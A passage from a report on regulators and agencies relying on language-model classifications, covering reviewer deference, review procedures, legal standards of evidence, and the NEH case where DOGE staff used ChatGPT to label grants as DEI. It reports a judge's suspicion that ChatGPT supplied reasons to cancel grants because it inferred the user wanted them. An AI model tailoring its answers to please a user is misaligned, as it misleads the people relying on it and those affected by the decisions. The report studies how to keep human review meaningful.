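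In the 1,000-item example, even a mild tendency to agree with the model matters. If reviewers accept a third of the 45 wrong flags because the model raised them, they will confirm 50 items instead of 35. The regulator would then accuse broadcasters over 15 programmes that independent coders had cleared, and would report the model's precision as 63 per cent when it is 44 per cent.

The French fact-checkers show no sign of simply accepting the flags. They reject at least 60 per cent going by the stated precision, and more than 80 per cent if the workload figures are right. They also have to find a source for every case they confirm, so agreeing with the model takes more work than clearing a segment. A low rejection rate would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the model is good or that reviewers defer to it. The regulator for Berlin and Brandenburg keeps no such figures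 for KIVI, so it can't tell whether its reviewers simply accept the flags.

### Running the review

Reviewers should judge each item before they see the model's code. The software shows the programme and the codebook, and the reviewer enters a code and marks the passage that supports it. The software then shows the model's code. Reviewers may change their answer, since the model's code may reflect a remark that they missed, but the software keeps both answers.

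Suppose reviewers first call 35 of the 80 flagged items breaches, then add 12 more after seeing the flags. Those 12 go to a colleague who has seen neither the flags nor the first reviewers' answers. If the colleague finds breaches in ten of them, the model is catching things that people overlook. If the colleague finds only two, the reviewers are deferring to the model.

Hiding the flag achieves little if every item in the queue has one. The agency should mix in unflagged items. If it chose them all at random, most would be so plainly acceptable that reviewers would soon guess which items the model had flagged. Half of the unflagged items could instead resemble flagged ones, such as heated phone-ins that the model cleared or programmes that a different model flagged.

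Reviewers also need the context that the model lacked. A short clip is enough to clear a flag when nothing in it could break the rule. To confirm a breach, a reviewer has to listen at least until the subject changes, and for due impariality has to hear the whole programme and look for linked ones. If the programmes in the example last an hour each, hearing all 80 would take two working weeks, but hearing only those that a clip can't clear might take one.

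Each time a reviewer overrules the model, the agency should record the station, the rule, the reviewer and the reason, such as a quotation, a later correction or a garbled transcript. If reviewers clear 80 per cent of flags on one station and 40 per cent on the others, the model probably misreads that station's style. If flags go to reviewers at random and one reviewer confirms twice as many as the others, the difference comes from the reviewer. When a broadcaster successfully contests a finding, the agency should log the finding as a mistake that its reviewers missed.

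Finally, people have to review some of the segments the model didn't flag on every station, including those with few flags. This takes the most work. In the French system, about 22,000 climate segments a month go unflagged. If reviewers checked 3,000 of them at random, which would take about 100 hours of listening, and found no misinformation, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, the model would miss 22 cases a month, compared with 66 confirmed, so its recall would be 75 per cent. Oversampling segments that are likely to be misses or spreading the sample over a year would reduce the work. The sample should also include some of the roughly 95,000 segments a month that contain no climate keyword, since neither the model nor a fact-checker checks them.

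## The standard a finding must meet before a sanction

A careful reviewer can confirm that a flagged programme breaks the codebook's rule. To punish the broadcaster, an agency also needs the legal power to act, a lawful test, and evidence that the broadcaster has had a fair chance to answer. In 2026 a federal court in New York examined a case in which officials had none of these three.

### How officials labelled the grants

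The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is the American agency that funds work in history, literature and similar subjects. In the first three days of April 2025, more than 1,400 recipients learned that their NEH grants, worth over $100 million in total, had ended. Scholarly associations and authors sued, and the lead case is *American Council of Learned Societies v. NEH*. On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

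In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end spending on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated every grant made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable. In March, two men in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had set up to cut costs. Neither had worked in government or judged humanities projects before.

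Fox searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "melting pot" and "gay", and sorted the results under headings that included "Craziest Grants". He then gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant that staff had rated not applicable. He asked whether the description did "relate at all to DEI", and requested a yes or no and an explanation in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it, and neither man read the applications.

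The prompt fails as a codebook in several ways. It has no definition, the unit is a summary of the project rather than the project, and the words "at all" set the lowest possible threshold. There is also no code for a description too short to judge. The answers included these:

| Project | ChatGPT's reason for "yes" |
|---|---|
| A whaling museum's new pavilion with a whale skeleton | It would create an "inclusive and impactful experience" |
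| Repairs to the oldest Dutch colonial building in Albany | It celebrates the architecture and culture of the period |
| An edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | It adds to the understanding of Roman history and law |
| Digital copies of Boston Pops concert broadcasts, 1958 to 1979 | It shares "valuable cultural heritage" |
| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | It describes the industry's influence on officials, followed by the tag "#DEI" |

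The museum's own description promised an "inclusive" exhibit, and ChatGPT may have reacted to that word. McMahon suspected instead that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. That is possible, but nobody tested it. The wording of the question could explain most of the answers, since nearly every humanities project relates in some way to somebody's history or culture.

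Fox copied the answers into the lists of grants to cancel, and 1,057 of the cancelled grants were labelled DEI. Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare the projects whose explanations showed no DEI component, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years were kept.

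Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", which would be a good defence if a person had then reviewed them. But the government could not identify a single grant that Fox had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT, and McMahon found no evidence of meaningful review. By contrast, the fact-checkers in the French climate monitoring reject most of the flags they receive.

DOGE staff sent the notices and typed McDonald's signature on them. One version, which McMahon reproduces, cited the agency's priorities and the President's agenda. It did not mention DEI or ChatGPT, and it said that exceptional circumstances ruled out the usual notification process. A historian who received it could not have disputed the label because the letter did not disclose it.

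### Why the cancellations were unlawful

McMahon held first that DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants. Congress gave the power over them to NEH's chairperson, not DOGE, and the chairperson must normally wait for an expert council's advice before approving or refusing an application. McDonald's name on the letters made no difference, because DOGE had chosen which grants to cancel and overruled McDonald's objections.

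Under this part of the ruling, a contractor or campaign group can suggest cases to a regulator, but the person named in the statute has to decide them. If that person approves every flag without reading it, a broadcaster can reasonably ask who made the decision. McMahon was considering people from another office, not software, so a court would have to extend the reasoning to cover flags produced by software.

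The second ground was the First Amendment. A government can choose its own message and need not fund anyone else's. But McMahon found that NEH's grants support the recipients' speech, not the government's, and that officials may not withdraw them because they dislike a viewpoint. Officials had done so by cancelling grants for a perceived link to DEI. They had also penalised recipients for a perceived association with the Biden administration, which had awarded the grants.

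The third was the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. A court will accept government use of race only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it also applies demanding tests to religion and sex. In hundreds of instances, ChatGPT's stated reason was that a project concerned a particular group. One such project was a documentary about the Colfax massacre, in which white attackers killed Black Americans in Louisiana in 1873. Fox testified that the project counted as DEI because it focused on "a singular race". McMahon held that the cancellations would fail even the most lenient test, because a project's link to a racial group does not measure its merit or waste.

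McMahon also compared two projects about veterans. ChatGPT answered yes for a series of discussions on Chinese American veterans and no for a reading programme with veterans in West Texas. This resembles the test in which an agency swaps the parties' names, but it is much weaker evidence because the descriptions differed in other ways. For example, the first also mentioned recognising the veterans' contributions. Deleting "Chinese American" and running the same description again would have isolated the effect of that phrase. The ruling did not need that experiment because race appeared so often in the recorded reasons.

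### Who made the classification

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon replied that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. McMahon compared the argument to that of a lawyer who blames a chatbot for invented case citations in a brief.

McMahon rejected the argument again under equal protection. Once officials adopt a model's classifications as part of an official act, they are the government's own classifications. A lawyer asked Fox whether he had done anything to ensure that ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI would not discriminate by race, and Fox said no.

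On this reasoning, an agency that adopts a model's codes is also responsible for its errors. In the tests on hate speech, one model missed insults aimed at women more often than the same insults aimed at other groups. A regulator that relied on such a model could hardly defend the unequal protection by blaming the company that trained it. But McMahon's ruling concerned officials who adopted the answers wholesale, and a court might well treat a flag differently if a person had judged the item independently.

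### The ruling set no measurement standard

The ruling does not set a standard for how accurate an agency's model must be. The government had objected that a court would need to examine each grant to see whether the DEI label was right. McMahon answered that the label's accuracy did not matter, since officials had cancelled the grants because of it. Even with a careful definition, trained coders and a model that never made a mistake, the test would still have been unlawful and DOGE would have had no authority.

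The plaintiffs also claimed that the agency's action was "arbitrary and capricious", which might have led the court to discuss accuracy. American courts can set aside agency action on that ground, such as when an agency ignores relevant data or gives no satisfactory explanation. The court in McMahon did not decide the claim, because the plaintiffs had already won and recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court had left it unclear whether a district court could hear such a claim about grants. So the case cannot support an argument that, for example, a kappa below 0.8 makes a sanction unlawful.

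The litigation did show how much depends on the records. The government first produced 27 documents as its complete account of the decision. They contained no explanation of how officials had chosen the grants and nothing about keyword searches or AI. In December 2025 McMahon found the account incomplete and ordered more disclosure. About 3,700 further documents followed, and these revealed the prompt and the spreadsheets. Without the spreadsheets, the plaintiffs might have had no case. Officials had also lost messages on Signal, an app that can delete them automatically. McMahon imposed no penalty because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone meant to deprive them of evidence.

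The court declared the cancellations void, ordered the government to withdraw the notices and barred it from cancelling the grants again on similar grounds, but did not order any payment. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The scholarly associations had separately appealed in August 2025 against an earlier order that dismissed some of their claims, according to the Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. The appeal court could uphold the result for lack of authority alone, and might then never consider the reasoning about ChatGPT.

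### Evidence rules in American courts

In American federal courts, expert testimony that relies on a language model's codes must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony rests on sufficient facts and a reliable method, and that the expert applied the method reliably to the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors that help a judge decide whether a method is reliable. The list is flexible, and no factor is decisive. The right-hand column applies each factor to content coding.

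| Daubert factor | What a party relying on model codes could show |
|---|---|
| Somebody can test the method, and has | A comparison with independent human codes on a random sample |
| Peer review and publication | A published codebook, prompt and validation study |
| The known or potential error rate | Precision and recall on content like the disputed item |
| Standards that control how people use the method | A fixed model version, and a written rule for combining repeated runs |
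| General acceptance among specialists | Support from researchers for this particular use |

The last factor is the hardest to satisfy. Many researchers accept language models for estimating how common something is, but fewer would accept them for deciding a single case, and Camuffo and colleagues advise against that use where the result has legal consequences. Rule 702 is another obstacle because it requires reliable application to the case. A model that codes news bulletins well may code late-night phone-ins poorly, so a strong record on bulletins would not help a party whose case concerns phone-ins.

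A party might try to avoid these questions by submitting the model's output without an expert, which would leave the other side with nobody to cross-examine. Proposed Rule 707 would require the output to meet the requirements of Rule 702 if a witness giving the same evidence would have to meet them. The proposal exempts the output of simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published it for comment from August 2025 to February 2026. On the usual timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027.

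These rules govern trials, and American agencies are mostly free to consider evidence that a court would exclude. But when a statute requires a formal hearing, the Administrative Procedure Act allows a sanction only if "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence" supports it. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981) the Supreme Court read this to mean that the agency must prove its case on the balance of probabilities. The grant recipients had no hearing, so the rule did not help them.

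### Rules in Europe and Britain

Under Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, an online service that removes or restricts a user's post must give the user a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts, the legal or contractual ground, the ways to appeal, and whether software detected the post or made the decision. Article 20 gives users of all but small platforms at least six months to complain. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the decisions may not be based on automated means alone.

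A platform can therefore let a model remove a post, but a person has to be involved if the user objects. The user learns that software played a part but not how often it is wrong about posts like hers. Article 15 requires services to publish indicators of their software's accuracy and possible rate of error, but these figures are general, and the error rate could be much higher for, say, posts containing reclaimed slurs. The articles bind the companies that host content, not the regulators that supervise them, but a regulator would find it awkward to give a broadcaster less protection than a platform must give a user.

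Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, applies more widely. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises, all of which require safeguards.

Having a person sign each decision may not be enough to avoid the article. The EU's Court of Justice limited this option in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan because of her score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision and that SCHUFA had only supplied a number. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

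A regulator's internal flag differs somewhat from a score that one company sells to another, but by analogy, reviewers who confirm nearly every flag would be drawing strongly on the model, while reviewers who judge each programme before seeing its code would not. The article protects only human beings, so a presenter or the author of a post could invoke it, but a broadcasting company could not. The European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in November 2025, so anyone relying on it should check the text in force. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the article with more permissive rules, which treat a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". Fox's procedure would almost certainly have failed that test.

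British law goes further towards a measurement standard in one narrow area. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can order an online service to use accredited technology to find terrorist content or child sexual abuse material. Accreditation means the technology meets minimum standards of accuracy, which the Secretary of State approves and publishes after advice from Ofcom. In December 2024, Ofcom consulted on what to advise. Before issuing an order, Ofcom must obtain a report from a skilled person, warn the service and consider its representations.

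These standards do not cover impartiality, most kinds of harm, or tools that Ofcom uses itself. They would also be difficult to copy for impartiality. Investigators can often establish whether an image shows child abuse, so a tester can assemble examples whose classification few people would dispute. An accuracy figure for due impartiality, however, depends on who coded the examples.

In broadcasting, the safeguard is Ofcom's procedure. Ofcom can investigate after a complaint or on its own initiative. It obtains the recording, tells the broadcaster which rules are in question and asks for comments. It then sends a preliminary view, which the broadcaster can answer before Ofcom decides and publishes its reasons. Before imposing a fine, Ofcom must go through a further stage in which the broadcaster can respond again, and it reserves fines for breaches that are serious, deliberate, repeated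 or reckless.

A model's flag could presumably start this process, as a viewer's complaint does. It could not replace the later stages, because the broadcaster's answer often involves things that aren't in any transcript, such as GB News's plans for further programmes after the one with Rishi Sunak.

### Why a high probability does not settle one case

Most of these procedures use the civil standard of proof, under which a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. Suppose 95 of every 100 programmes flagged by a regulator's model are breaches, after allowing for errors and for how rare breaches are. Each flagged programme is then 95 per cent likely to be a breach, so it seems the regulator could fine all 100 broadcasters without listening to any of the programmes.

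Courts have long been reluctant to find against someone on statistical odds alone. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a woman in Massachusetts said a bus had forced her car off the road at night. She could not identify the bus, but only one company was licensed to run buses on that street. The state's highest court held that this was not enough, even if the odds favoured her. In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. With no other evidence, each spectator is 50.1 per cent likely to have got in without paying. If that probability were enough, the organiser could sue all 1,000 and win every case, including those against the 499 who bought tickets.

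Philosophers disagree about what the evidence lacks. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that evidence should be causally connected to the fact in dispute. The number of unpaid seats has no such connection with what any one spectator did. In 2012 David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed asking instead whether the evidence would have been different if the accusation were false. An eyewitness would probably not have reported seeing a spectator climb the fence if that spectator had bought a ticket, but the count of 501 unpaid seats would have been much the same.

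As evidence, a model's flag falls between eyewitness testimony and the rodeo figure. The model processed this programme's transcript, so the flag depends on what people said in it. But if the model is detecting anger, it would have flagged a heated phone-in whether or not anyone had put the other side. The regulator can partly check this for a single programme by adding a fair summary of the opposing view to the transcript, leaving the anger in, and running the model again. If the flag remains, it was poor evidence that the programme left out the opposing view.

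The 95 per cent is a fact about the other programmes in the sample, and it changes with the programmes chosen for comparison. Suppose people have checked 200 flags:

| Flagged programmes checked | Breaches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 190 | 95% |
| The 40 phone-ins among them | 32 | 80% |
| The 10 late-night phone-ins | 5 | 50% |

A late-night phone-in belongs to all three groups. The narrowest group resembles it most, but it contains only ten programmes, so the true share could lie anywhere from about 24 to 76 per cent. The probability that this broadcaster broke the rule therefore depends on which group the regulator chooses.

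The usual reply, which the legal scholar Frederick Schauer has defended at length, is that all evidence is probabilistic. Eyewitnesses pick out the wrong person, and honest people misremember. English courts have let a jury consider a case that rested on DNA left at the scene, which links a suspect to a crime through a statistic. If a court may believe a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time, it seems perverse to refuse a model that is right 95 per cent of the time.

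The reply is right that uncertainty alone is no reason to exclude a model's code. But a DNA match is far stronger evidence than a 95 per cent probability. Courts also usually rely on such evidence because nobody can watch the crime again, whereas the regulator can listen to the broadcast. Nobody disputes what the callers said. Inferring from other programmes whether this one was fair would save the regulator an hour's work, but the broadcaster would bear the risk of error.

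The two cases also differ in what is uncertain. The court is trying to find out whether a spectator paid. With due impartiality, all the facts may be known, and the question is whether a wide enough range of views appeared. A 95 per cent score then predicts that the human coders would call the programme a breach, but predicting that judgement is not the same as making it, just as a reliable forecast of a jury's verdict would not be a verdict.

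Fining broadcasters based on the score would also weaken the rule. Enoch and colleagues point out that people have less reason to obey a law if the evidence against them hardly depends on what they do. If a heated station will be fined whether or not it lets the other side speak, it gains nothing by doing so.

Some rules concern totals, and for these a sample provides direct evidence. Contractors who audit claims to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, can have people review each claim in a random sample from a clinic, work out the average overpayment and demand repayment for all the clinic's claims. They usually demand only the lower end of the estimated range, so that most of the uncertainty favours the clinic. The law allows this method only when a clinic has a sustained or high level of error, or when efforts to teach it the rules have failed. The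 clinic can dispute the decisions on individual claims and the way the contractor drew the sample. A broadcasting regulator could use this method to enforce a quota for regional programmes, but not to decide a complaint about one phone-in.

### What the case file should hold

The table below synthesizes the rulings, rules and studies above. No court or regulator has adopted it as a standard. The last column gives what McMahon's opinion records for the grants.

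| What the file should hold | Detail | In the NEH case |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The legal rule, the agency's reading of it, and the date | No definition of DEI |
| Codebook | The frozen text, with borderline examples | One question, with the words "at all" |
| Model and prompt | Version, settings, the full instructions, and every other set-up tried | The prompt, and the name ChatGPT |
| Input | The recording, the transcript and any context the model received | Short descriptions |
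| Output | The code from each run, with the model's explanation | Answers pasted into spreadsheets |
| Reference sample | How the agency drew it, who coded it and how well they agreed | None mentioned |
| Error rates | Precision and recall on similar content, with their margins | None mentioned |
| Human reasons | The reviewer's first code, the passages relied on, and a reply to the accused party's case | ChatGPT's explanations, some of which Fox defended later under oath |
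| Decision | Who decided, when, and under what legal power | DOGE staff, in the acting chairman's name |

The human reasons matter most, because they have to justify the finding on their own. An agency can check this by deleting every reference to the model from the draft decision. If the remaining text still identifies the passages, applies the rule and answers the broadcaster, the model has only helped to find the case. Otherwise, the agency has been relying on the model's probability.

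Error rates on similar content take the most preparation, because an agency that collects them after a dispute begins will appear to have chosen a convenient sample. It could, for example, check 100 flagged phone-ins in advance. If 90 were breaches, the precision would be 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 83 to 94 per cent. The agency should publish the figure even if it is low. If precision were 40 per cent, a finding that a reviewer had properly explained could still stand, but the reviewer would have reason to doubt the flag.

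Ofcom requires television stations to keep recordings of their output for 60 days and radio stations for 42, so an agency that runs a model over last year's transcripts may flag programmes whose recordings no longer exist. It should either code output within those periods or keep its own copy of the audio. A transcript alone is a poor substitute, since it may attribute a remark to the wrong speaker or miss a sarcastic tone.

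### What the accused party needs

To contest a finding, a broadcaster needs to know that the agency used a model and what question the model answered. The grant recipients learned this only through litigation. The agency should send the file with its preliminary view, because a broadcaster can't respond usefully to reasons it hasn't seen.

A broadcaster facing a sanction needs more than access to the algorithm. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. For a broadcaster, the equivalent is a statement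 such as "the flag disappears if the presenter's question at 21:40 is followed by an answer".

The broadcaster should also be able to run the model again. The agency would need to supply the exact transcript, the full prompt and the same version of the model, which is easier if it has stored an open model. Getting the same code again would show only that the model is consistent, so the broadcaster should also be free to try its own edits, such as hiding the station's name or swapping the parties. The broadcaster should have to report all of its attempts, as the agency does.

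Some parts of the file, such as the anchor set and any keyword lists, ought to stay confidential. But if the agency keeps them entirely secret, others have to take its word on the point in dispute. A workable compromise is to show them to an independent expert, or to the broadcaster's expert under a duty of confidence, and let a court settle any remaining disagreement. The Court of Justice took a similar approach to trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet*, leaving the authority or court to balance them against the customer's right to an explanation.

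GB News could afford to take Ofcom to court, but a community radio station run by volunteers cannot afford to hire somebody to test a language model. The agency could run and pay for a reasonable number of tests at the station's request, since Pita's comparison of two prompting methods cost only about €30. A station should also be able to defend itself without understanding the model, by ignoring the technical file and arguing that the reviewer misread the programme.

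A broadcaster may accept the finding against it but complain that the model misses more breaches on other kinds of station. To show this, it would need the model's recall for each kind of station and the number of programmes that people checked. The NEH ruling suggests that American courts will examine how officials selected their targets, at least where they used race or viewpoint. It is much less certain whether any court would set aside a correct finding because the model overlooked a rival's breaches.
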